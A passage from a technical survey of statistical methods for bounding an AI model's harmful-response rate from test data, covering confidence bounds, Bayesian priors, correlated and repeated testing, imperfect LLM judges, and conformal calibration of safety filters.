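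Halving the zero-failure bound takes twice as many prompts, while halving the Hoeffding bound takes four times as many. A Hoeffding bound of 0.1% would require about 1.5 million tests with no harmful responses, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure bound. Hoeffding's bound is closer to the exact bound when the observed rate is near one half. If 1,500 of the 3,000 responses were harmful, Hoeffding's bound would be 52.2% and the exact bound 51.5%. Sharper inequalities in the same family let the exponent depend on the rate, and Chernoff's gives exactly the zero-failure bound when no responses are harmful.

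Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when the judge gives graded scores, such as a severity between 0 and 1, because Clopper–Pearson needs a count. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses both to choose the instructions for a language model that screens inputs for attacks. It applies Clopper–Pearson to the share of attacks missed and Hoeffding to usefulness for benign inputs. This division makes sense because an error of two percentage points may be tolerable in a usefulness score but would exceed a missed-attack target of 1%.

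### How many prompts a test needs

Solving the zero-failure equation for n instead of p gives the number of clean tests that a claim requires:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Rate to rule out | Clean tests at 95% | Clean tests at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Bounding a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many prompts. To bound the rate at one in a million, a plain test needs more prompts than the roughly 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed across four OpenAI releases. Rates that small require methods that don't rely on failures occurring by chance.

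The table gives the number of prompts needed if none of them produces a harmful response, but a model whose true rate is below the claimed rate may still fail the test. If a developer runs 2,995 prompts to support a claim of 0.1% and the assistant's true rate is 0.05%, the test will be clean only about 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.01%, it will be clean 74% of the time. For a 90% chance of a clean test, the true rate must be about 1/28 of the claimed rate, whatever rate is claimed.

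Allowing some failures makes a good model more likely to pass but requires more prompts. With 10,511 tests, the developer can still claim the 0.1% bound after up to five harmful responses. A model with a true rate of 0.05% would pass this test about 57% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would almost always pass. The developer has to choose the number of tests beforehand, because adding prompts until the bound looks good enough invalidates the 95% guarantee.

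Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes many more prompts than bounding either model's harmful-response rate. Kaur calculates that testers need 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to bound one model's rate at 1%. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% with the same probability takes about 37,000 prompts per model. A developer whose new assistant gives no harmful responses to 3,000 prompts therefore has a sound bound on its rate, but very little basis for claiming that it is half as harmful as the last version.

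### Starting from a prior belief

A confidence bound uses only the test results. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test, and updates it with the results. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that this assistant's rate is below a given figure, which a confidence level doesn't.

For yes/no results, the arithmetic is easy if the prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. This prior is roughly equivalent to having already run *a* + *b* tests and seen *a* harmful responses. After *n* more tests with no harmful responses, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* + *n*.

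When there are no failures in the data, the bound depends heavily on the prior parameter a. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) and the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) are two common "noninformative" priors, meant to add no information, but they give different bounds after 3,000 responses with no failures. Priors based on real experience widen the range of bounds further.

| Prior | Roughly equivalent to | Expected rate after the test | Rate that the true rate is 95% likely to be below |
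|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 1 harmful response in 2 tests | 0.033% | 0.0998% |
| Jeffreys (0.5, 0.5) | half a harmful response in 1 test | 0.017% | 0.064% |
| Good earlier version (1, 9999) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.008% | 0.023% |
| Worse earlier version (5, 4995) | 5 in 5,000 | 0.063% | 0.114% |

The uniform prior reproduces the rule of three almost exactly, but it puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which is unreasonable for a chat assistant trained to refuse harmful requests. Winkler and colleagues make this objection about medical risks. They also show that the 95% point approaches zero as a and b shrink towards zero together. In their view, the analysis can't be called objective when equally respectable neutral priors give such different results.

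They recommend instead an informative prior that reflects what is actually known. In an example they took from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a new contrast agent for X-rays caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent was known to cause reactions in 0.15% of patients, so they chose a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%. After they updated the prior with the 167 patients, there was a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.11%.

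That is much lower than 1.8%, and much of the improvement comes from the prior. The prior also accounts for much of the improvement in the third row of the table above, where it counts as 10,000 tests and the actual test had 3,000. If the developer's belief about the earlier version doesn't carry over to the new one, the 0.023% is of little use. A published Bayesian figure should therefore come with its prior, and preferably with the result under a more sceptical prior as well.

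Winkler and colleagues also object to using an upper bound as an input to another calculation, where it may no longer be cautious. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate comes from the rule of three, the chance that she had the disorder is about 2%. With the expected rate from their posterior it is about 5%, so using the upper bound made the danger look smaller.

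A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that flags harmful responses. Suppose the monitor catches every harmful response, one response in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless responses. A developer who used the upper bound of 0.1% as the false-alarm rate would calculate that only 9% of flags are correct. The expected rate under a uniform prior, 0.033%, gives 23%. The first figure would mislead someone deciding whether to have people review flagged responses.

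Quigley and colleagues want a single best estimate, rather than a worst case, so that people can compare procedures. For a test with no failures they propose 2/(5n), which is 0.013% in the running example. They illustrate it with a hospital where 0.4% of feeding tube insertions had gone wrong. After a change in procedure, 125 tubes went in without trouble. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, which is too high to show an improvement. Their formula gives 0.32%, which they take to suggest one. But if the change had done nothing, there would still have been about a 61% chance of 125 safe insertions. The estimate may be a reasonable guess about the rate, but it is very weak evidence of an improvement.

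### How far a clean test moves the odds

Kaur's method makes that last kind of reasoning precise. Take two specific rates, an unacceptable one p₁ and an acceptable one p₀, and divide the chance of a clean test under p₁ by its chance under p₀:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

Λ multiplies the prior odds on p₁. If Λ is close to 1, the clean test hardly changes those odds, and if it is close to zero, the test is strong evidence for the lower rate.

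Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. The chance that 520 prompts produce no harmful response is 59.4% if the true rate is 0.1% and 77.1% if it is 0.05%. The first chance is 0.77 times the second, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 44% after seeing no harmful responses. The expected number of harmful responses is about 0.5 at the higher rate and about 0.26 at the lower, so seeing none is unsurprising at either rate.

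For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the expected numbers of harmful responses are 5.2 and 2.6, and the chances of a test with none are 0.54% and 7.4%, a ratio of 0.073. Someone who started at even odds between the two rates would now give the 1% rate a probability of about 7%. The test is the same size, but its evidence is much stronger here because some harmful responses would be expected at these rates.

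This is evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%, which is different from evidence that the rate is 0.5%. The clean result would be far more likely at a rate of 0.1% than at either of those rates. Comparing only 0.5% and 1% can't reveal this, which is one reason to report the upper bound alongside the ratio.

Kaur bases the ratio a developer should require on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates are equally likely before testing, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. Reaching that ratio when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% takes 9,204 clean prompts, and the developer's 3,000 bring it down only to 0.22. By that standard the test is about a third of the size it should be, even though its 0.0998% bound is valid. The standard is a bit artificial because it treats a rate of 0.05% as acceptable and 0.1% as a disaster,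 and few real harms increase that sharply when the rate doubles.

Kaur is the paper's only author and works at a company laboratory (APIsec Research Labs), and the paper is a preprint, so its figures are worth checking independently. Recalculating the two ratios, 0.77 and 0.073, and the required sample sizes gives the same values. The text slightly overstates the number of clean prompts needed to rule out a rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, giving it as more than 2,995 when exactly 2,995 are enough.

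A more serious problem is the headline claim that, above a certain rate, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single harmful response and "outweighs" it. For 520 prompts, the paper correctly calculates that rate as 0.133%. But "outweighs" suggests that the two results point in opposite directions, when both favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%. A single harmful response favours the lower rate because about five would be expected at 1%. Kaur acknowledges this change of direction in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. It also occurs in the running example, where one harmful response in 3,000 would still favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of about 2.2.

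The paper also argues that no feasible benchmark can provide useful evidence of safety for very rare harms. It assumes a ceiling of 100,000 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful response, the odds that the harm rate is some value below about 0.0014%, rather than half that value, fall by less than half. This is correct for that ceiling, but the ceiling is Kaur's assumption about budgets. Williams and colleagues' 1.3 million conversations average about 325,000 per release, so at least one company can exceed it.

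Red-teaming campaigns, in which testers actively try to make a model misbehave, can also reduce the ratio. Kaur extends the formula to these campaigns by replacing the two harmful-response rates with the chances that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. In one illustrative example, a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones gives a ratio of 0.11 if it fails once. Getting the same ratio from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 without a harmful response when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, it takes five failures in a row to reach a similar ratio of 0.13. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failed campaign informative.

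Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because the testers choose each message based on the previous replies. To use the formula, they also have to measure how often such campaigns succeed against a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report that success rate.

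## Correcting for dependent prompts, repeated testing and judge errors

The 0.0998% bound assumes 3,000 independent trials, a single test planned in advance, and a judge that makes no mistakes. If any of these assumptions fails, the calculated bound is usually too low, and finding no harmful responses does not show whether the assumptions hold.

### Prompts that repeat one another

Suppose the 3,000 prompts are really 300 requests, each in ten wordings, and the assistant treats all ten wordings of a request alike. After the first response to each request, the other nine add no information, so the test has only 300 independent results. The zero-failure bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, about ten times the original figure.

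Real wordings agree only partly. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between groups (here, between requests). It is 0 if the wordings are independent and 1 if they always agree. If each result has variance v, and two results in the same group have covariance ρv, the variance of the total over m wordings is

$$mv + m(m-1)\rho v = mv\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

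The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives an effective sample size. Even a small correlation can reduce that size substantially when groups are large. Kaur calculates that at ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25.

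Putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is a shortcut. The design effect describes the variance of a count, whereas the zero-failure bound needs the chance that the count is zero. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each request has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean r. The parameters of that distribution are a = r(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − r)(1 − ρ)/ρ, and the chance that all m wordings of a request get harmless responses is

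$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1} \frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

The bound is the value of r at which this, raised to the 300th power, equals 5%. The two methods compare as follows when 300 requests in ten wordings produce no harmful responses.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective tests | Bound from effective tests | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1,579 | 0.190% | 0.143% |
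| 0.5 | 5.5 | 545 | 0.548% | 0.341% |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 0.994% | 0.994% |

The shortcut is too cautious in the middle rows, but it gets the direction right. Both methods need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures because the results have no variance. The developer can estimate ρ from an earlier model that sometimes failed, but that estimate may not apply to the new model. It is safer to count requests instead of wordings, and to treat a request as failed if any of its wordings fails. The rate of failed requests is never lower than the average failure rate over wordings, so the 0.99% bound holds for any ρ if the 300 requests are independent draws.

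Published correlations vary a lot. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 models on questions built from industrial maintenance rules, with about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.896, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this raised the margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Results for related harmful requests are probably less correlated, since Grok-3's rewrites of a harmful query sometimes had elicitation probabilities several orders of magnitude apart. But the correlation may still be large. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

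### Two rates in the Claude 2 model card

Sampling several responses to one prompt also creates groups. In the 2023 Claude 2 model card, 4 of 328 prompts were flagged, a rate per prompt of 1.22%. The rate per response depends on how many of the 20 responses to those four prompts were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%.

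Someone who sends a message once faces the rate per response, while someone who can press "retry" four times faces the rate per prompt, which may be up to five times as high.

According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected, so responses to the same prompt were correlated, but not perfectly. A reader who assumed the worst case of 20 harmful responses and treated all 1,640 responses as independent would get a 95% interval of about 0.75% to 1.9%. This is too narrow, because the 328 prompts support only an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from frontier developers and found none that reported enough about the correlation between responses to the same prompt for a reader to correct for it.

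### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the assistant's true rate is exactly 0.1%, so a claim of "below 0.1%" is false. The developer runs 2,995 prompts and finds one harmful response, which is too many to support the claim. One failure in 4,742 prompts would support it, so the developer keeps testing. After a second failure, the developer extends the test to 6,294 prompts, and so on up to five failures in 10,511. Each of these six checks alone has a 5% chance of supporting the false claim, but the chance that at least one does is about 13%. A developer who never stopped testing would be certain to get a supporting result eventually. A test size that nobody announced beforehand is a warning sign.

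The simplest correction uses the union bound, under which the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. If the developer plans six checks and allows each a 0.83% chance of error, the chance of any error stays within 5%. The first check then needs 4,786 clean prompts instead of 2,995.

A confidence sequence remains valid however many times the developer checks the results. It is a series of upper bounds, one after each test, chosen so that with 95% probability none of them ever falls below the true rate. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the rate is 0.1%, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the gambler's expected wealth never rises above one dollar, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore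 reject the hypothesis if the wealth reaches 20 dollars, whatever the reason for stopping the tests at that point.

For example, the gambler could put half the dollar on "no harmful responses" and the other half on a rate of 0.03%. Each harmless response multiplies the first half by 1/0.999 and the second by 0.9997/0.999. A harmful response reduces the first half to zero and multiplies the second by 0.3. If no response is harmful, the test rules out a rate of 0.1% after 3,378 prompts, compared with 2,995 for a test of fixed size. If one is harmful, it takes 6,987 prompts, compared with 4,742. The betting test needs more prompts, but the developer can check the results after every response and stop at any point. The developer has to choose the split between the bets before the test starts.

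### Choosing the best of 20 versions

A developer who tests 20 versions and releases one with a clean result has a similar problem. If all 20 have a true rate of 0.12%, each has a 2.7% chance of a clean test. The chance that at least one tests clean, and is wrongly judged to be below 0.1%, is about 42%.

The union bound handles this as well. With 20 versions, each may have only a 0.25% chance of error, and the zero-failure bound becomes

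$$1 - 0.0025^{1/3000} \approx 0.2\%$$

This is the same bound that the rule of three gives for half as many prompts, because 0.0025 is 0.05 squared. The correction must count every version tested, including any that the developer abandoned and never mentioned. It doesn't require different prompts for each version, so the developer can test them all on the same 3,000.

If prompts are plentiful, the developer can instead choose among the versions using one set of prompts, then test only the chosen version on 3,000 new prompts. The choice then doesn't depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the bound goes back to 0.1%.

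### Patching the model on its test failures

Suppose the first test finds two harmful responses. The developer trains the assistant to refuse those two prompts, runs the same 3,000 again, finds no harmful responses and reports a bound of 0.1%. The training may have taught the assistant only to recognise those two prompts. In that case the harmful-response rate over D has hardly changed, and the correct bound is still the 0.21% that two failures in 3,000 support. Even if the training did lower the rate, the second result doesn't show by how much.

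Testing the patched assistant on new prompts from D solves the problem, but new prompts with human labels are expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to reuse a held-out set a limited number of times. The analyst queries the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the analyst requests an average, the algorithm compares the training set's figure with the held-out one. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

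Thresholdout adds too much noise to suit rates near 0.1%. Its answers can depend on any single held-out example to a degree of at most 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ the scale of the noise and n the size of the held-out set. Keeping this limit at 1 with 3,000 examples and a budget of 20 requires a σ of about 1.3 percentage points, 13 times the rate the developer wants to bound.

Another approach is to return only "yes" or "no", as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turned this into exact tests for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and check each change on the same benchmark. Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any. The agent's next proposal can then depend on the benchmark only through the list of past decisions. Before round t, with p changes accepted so far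 and K candidates per round, there are

$$\binom{t-1}{p} K^p$$

possible lists. REUSE applies the union bound to all of them, so a 5% error limit covers every comparison that could arise.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposals each, and they judged the accepted changes on 50,000 examples that no method had seen. On a benchmark of 2,000 examples, accepting the best-scoring proposal each time led to 75 false improvements in 30 runs, about a fifth of all accepted changes. REUSE accepted none and reached almost the same final accuracy. A plain union bound over all 1,600 comparisons also produced no false improvements, so the experiment doesn't show that counting decision lists was necessary. But REUSE found far more of the real improvements than the union bound did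 (a gain of 7.02 percentage points against 2.35), probably because it uses most of its error allowance in the early rounds.

The same argument covers the developer's patches. If each retest returns only "clean" or "not clean", and the developer stops at the first clean one, the only history that can lead to a given retest is an unbroken run of "not clean" results. Twenty rounds of patching therefore need the same correction as 20 versions, and the bound is 0.2%. But patching normally requires knowing which prompts failed. The developer has to get that information from a separate development set, because the argument no longer holds once anyone reads the failures in the test set.

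### From flagged responses to harmful ones

So far the judge has been perfect. Two numbers describe a judge that isn't. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and its specificity, c, is the probability that it passes a harmless one. Flags come from harmful responses that it catches and from harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so the flagged rate is

$$f = s\,r + (1-c)(1-r)$$

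and solving for the harmful-response rate gives

$$r = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening.

If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and no false positives, f is 0.8r. The 3,000 clean results bound f at 0.0998%, so the bound on r is 0.0998% divided by 0.8, or 0.125%. If the developer had only 300 independent requests, chose the best of 20 versions and used this judge, all three corrections would apply, and the bound would be about 2.5% instead of 0.1%.

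False alarms have the opposite effect on the raw count. A judge with 99% specificity flags about 30 of 3,000 responses even if none is harmful. Lee and colleagues show that the flagged rate overstates harm whenever the true rate is below a break-even point, which is 4.8% for a judge with this specificity and a sensitivity of 80%. Correcting the flagged rate can't recover much precision, because the sampling noise in 30 false alarms is larger than the harm the test is meant to detect. With 30 flags and both error rates known exactly, the corrected bound is about 0.45%.

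A developer can have people read the 30 flagged responses and discard the false alarms. The only errors left to correct for are then the harmful responses that the judge missed.

### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

To estimate the judge's sensitivity, the developer counts how many responses it flags from a set that people have confirmed as harmful. If it flags 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the developer can be 97.5% confident only that the sensitivity is at least 66%. The upper bound on the flagged rate must also hold with 97.5% confidence, so that the two chances of error add up to 5%. That bound is 0.123%. Dividing it by the lower bound on sensitivity gives a 95% upper bound of 0.185% on the harmful-response rate.

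If one response in 1,000 is harmful, people have to read about 50,000 randomly chosen responses to find 50 harmful ones. Reading only the responses that the judge flagged is much quicker, but it doesn't show how many harmful responses the judge missed. A developer who can have people read 50,000 responses doesn't need the judge, because those labels alone would bound the rate far more tightly than 3,000 judged responses.

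Most developers would therefore use harmful responses from weaker models or from jailbreaks. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this because it uses the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless responses separately, so the mix of the two in the calibration set doesn't matter. But it assumes that the judge misses the same share of these borrowed examples as of the assistant's own rare failures. That seems doubtful, because safety training probably removes blatant failures first and leaves the ones that are hard to spot.

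Having the judge rate the same response several times doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times, and on its VerifyBench data the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The formula is the same design effect, with ratings in place of wordings. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of ratings is equivalent to only two independent ones.

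A judge's error rates also apply only to the instructions used when they were measured. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gave four small judge models records of AI agents' actions and a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation from run to run. The effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample, because half of the items the study used from its main benchmark were deliberately ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no changes beyond its normal variation. Still, a developer who measures a judge's sensitivity and then edits its prompt has to measure the sensitivity again.

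### Combining a few human labels with many judged ones

Several methods take a small set of responses with human labels and a large set with only the judge's labels, and try to get a better answer than the human labels could give alone. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is at least some threshold α, and certify the model if they can reject that. Their procedure has three steps:

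1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on the human-labelled set.
2. Convert α into the flagged rate that a model exactly at the threshold would produce.
3. Certify the model only if its flagged rate on the large set is below that figure by a margin that allows for chance in both sets.

The margin comes from the sum of the variances of the flagged rate, the estimated sensitivity and the estimated false-alarm rate. Fewer human labels make the margin larger and the test more cautious.

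The simulations used 100 human labels, 10,000 judged responses and a threshold of 25%. Other experiments used two datasets of toxic comments and hate speech, and responses from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. The test wrongly certified bad models about 5% of the time, as intended. With an accurate judge, it certified good models more often than a test on the human labels alone, but with a weaker judge it sometimes did worse. A version given the judge's true error rates beat every practical method, so having to estimate those rates caused much of the test's loss of power.

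Feng and colleagues describe the 5% limit as strict, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. One of those sizes is the number of human-labelled harmful responses. A hundred labelled responses would include about 25 harmful ones at a failure rate of 25%, but most likely none at 0.1%, so the judge's sensitivity could not be estimated. They list rare failures among the paper's limitations. Their condition for beating human labels is also hard to meet at such low rates. With a threshold of 0.1%, a true rate of 0.05% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 4,400 harmless responses.

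Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't model the judge's errors separately. It takes the flagged rate on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled set. Suppose the judge flags 1.05% of 100,000 responses. On another 3,000, it flags 30 (1%), and people find that two of those 30 (0.067%) are harmful and that it missed none. The estimate is

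$$1.05\% - (1\% - 0.067\%) \approx 0.12\%$$

The estimate is unbiased for any judge, as long as the 3,000 human-labeled responses are a random sample of the same responses. But here, adding the 100,000 extra responses raises the standard error from 0.05 percentage points with the human labels alone to about 0.18, because the judge's 28 false alarms add noise to the correction.

An improved version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for that weight. In this example the weight is about 0.065, and the judge reduces the variance by only about 6%. A judge that caught 80% of harmful responses and raised no false alarms would reduce it by more than three quarters. When harm is rare, false alarms therefore limit a judge's usefulness here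 much more than misses do.

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and Feng and colleagues found that it usually outperformed their own test. Lee and colleagues object that it can become biased when the human-labelled set differs from the test set. This objection matters when harm is rare, because the obvious way to get enough harmful responses for the human-labelled set is to collect them on purpose, and the set is then no longer a random sample.

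Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, deliberately accept some bias. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error of their estimates by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all responses alike, and by up to 30% compared with the strongest alternative when they also split the responses by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The lower error makes the method attractive for a best estimate, but an upper bound has to stay above the true rate 95% of the time, and a downward bias would make it fail more often than that.

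### Certificates for the judge itself

A certificate for a judge is an upper bound on how often it disagrees with the true label. It leads to a simple bound on harm. Every harmful response is either flagged or a judge error, so if e is the judge's error rate,

$$r \le f + e$$

This needs no separate estimate of sensitivity, but it adds the judge's error rate directly to the bound. If the certified error rate e is 1% and the judge flags none of 3,000 responses, the upper bound on the harmful-response rate is about 1.1%, provided that the two bounds split a total 5% chance of error. A judge with a low error rate can still be useless. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.1%.

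*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* produces such certificates from the same labelled examples that trained the judge. This would normally be unsafe, because a judge with enough adjustable parameters can memorise its training examples. The method fine-tunes only a very small adjustment to an existing safety model, then compresses that adjustment. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the compressed length in bits, since a short adjustment leaves little room for memorisation. Sharing one scaling factor across all the layers of Llama-Guard-3-8B, for example, cut the adjustment from 576 bits to 80.

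For a judge that makes no errors on 3,000 labelled examples, the paper's formula gives an upper bound on e, at 95% confidence, of about 13% with 576 bits and 2.3% with 80 bits. The ordinary zero-failure bound would give 0.1% without any fine-tuning, or with 3,000 further labelled examples kept out of training. The method is therefore most useful when labels are too scarce to set any aside, and even the 2.3% bound is more than 20 times the rate that the developer wants to claim.

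## Setting a safety filter to meet a target rate

Many developers put a classifier between the model and the user. It gives each response a harm score from 0 to 1, and the filter replaces any response that scores at or above a threshold t with a refusal. Lowering t blocks more harmful responses but also more harmless ones. The task is to choose t so that harmful responses get through at no more than a target rate α.

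A harmful pass is a harmful response that the filter lets through, and the harmful-pass rate here is the share of all prompts that result in one. Suppose the developer has a calibration set of 1,000 labelled responses and a target rate α of 1%. Choosing the loosest threshold with at most ten harmful passes fits the threshold to these particular responses, so on average the filter will do slightly worse on new ones. If the unfiltered rate is well above 1% and no two responses have the same score, filters chosen this way have an average true rate of 1.1%. With 100 calibration responses and one allowed harmful pass, the average would be about 2%.

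### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, removes this overshoot. The method needs a loss for each example i at each threshold t, written L_i(t). The loss must lie between 0 and some maximum B, and it must never rise when the filter tightens. In the example, the loss is 1 for a harmful pass and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. The developer then takes three steps:

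1. At each threshold, average the loss over the n calibration examples.
2. Keep the thresholds that satisfy the rule below.
3. Deploy the loosest of them.

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(t) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha, \qquad \hat R(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t)$$

The left-hand side is the average loss over n + 1 examples if the next one has the largest possible loss. With k harmful passes among 1,000 prompts, the rule becomes (k + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.01, so the developer can allow at most nine harmful passes. The developer can label responses from lowest to highest score and set the threshold at the score of the tenth harmful one. The responses above it don't need labels.

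In return, the expected loss on the next example is at most α:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,L_{n+1}(\hat t\,)\,] \le \alpha$$

The proof compares the deployed threshold with one that the developer could choose only by knowing the future:

1. Suppose the developer could also see the label of the next example. There would then be a loosest threshold t* at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α.
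2. The order of the examples makes no difference to t*. By exchangeability, the next example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at t* is their average loss, which is at most α.
3. The real developer can't see that label, so the rule assumes the worst loss, B. Any threshold that satisfies the rule would also satisfy the condition in step 1, so the deployed threshold is never looser than t*.
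4. Tightening the filter never raises the loss. The next example's loss at the deployed threshold is therefore no higher than at t*, and its expected value is at most α.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits this argument into two parts. A loss that never rises as the filter tightens makes the procedure "stable", and any stable procedure controls the risk. The split is useful because it may still be possible to prove stability another way when the loss sometimes rises.

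According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method also requires a target above 1/(n + 1) and a loss that falls to zero at the strictest settings, as it does for a filter that can block everything. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model in the loss must stay fixed and exchangeability must hold given its training data, so a developer who retrains the filter on the calibration set can't keep the threshold. The paper also gives a construction that improves any valid method of this kind, including a version of conformal risk control. If a judge supplied the calibration labels, the method controls the rate of responses that the judge would flag.

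The guarantee doesn't require a good filter. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this whole family of methods controls the risk regardless of how well the underlying model fits. A filter with nearly random scores can still meet the 1% target, but only by blocking a large share of the harmless responses. A poor filter therefore hurts users with harmless requests, and α doesn't measure how much.

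### An average over calibrations or a bound on one filter

The expectation in the guarantee is taken over both the next example and the draw of the calibration set. It therefore averages over all the filters the procedure could have produced, but the developer deploys only one of them. In the worked example, about 46% of calibration sets lead to a filter with a true rate above 1%, and one in 20 leads to a rate above about 1.57%. Filters with lower rates offset these in the average.

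*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), by Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, instead guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw, the deployed filter's true rate of harmful passes is at most α. The paper's prediction sets are sets of possible labels output by a classifier, but the mathematics also fits filters, because a stricter filter passes a subset of what a looser one passes. The developer starts at the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step, computing an upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful passes at each step, and deploys the last threshold before the bound exceeds α.

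The developer can check hundreds of thresholds in this way without a union bound. The true rate only rises as the filter loosens, so it crosses α at one point. To deploy a filter whose true rate exceeds α, the developer would have to loosen past that point, which can happen only if the confidence bound there is below the true rate. The probability of this is at most δ, however many thresholds the developer checks.

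For a 1% target with δ at 5%, Clopper–Pearson bounds allow at most four harmful passes in 1,000 calibration prompts, because four passes give a bound of 0.91% and five give 1.05%. The table compares the two methods at this target, under the same assumptions about scores and the unfiltered rate as before.

| | Conformal risk control | Risk-controlling prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passes allowed in 1,000 | 9 | 4 |
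| Average true rate of the resulting filters | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Calibration sets that lead to a true rate above 1% | 46% | 3% |
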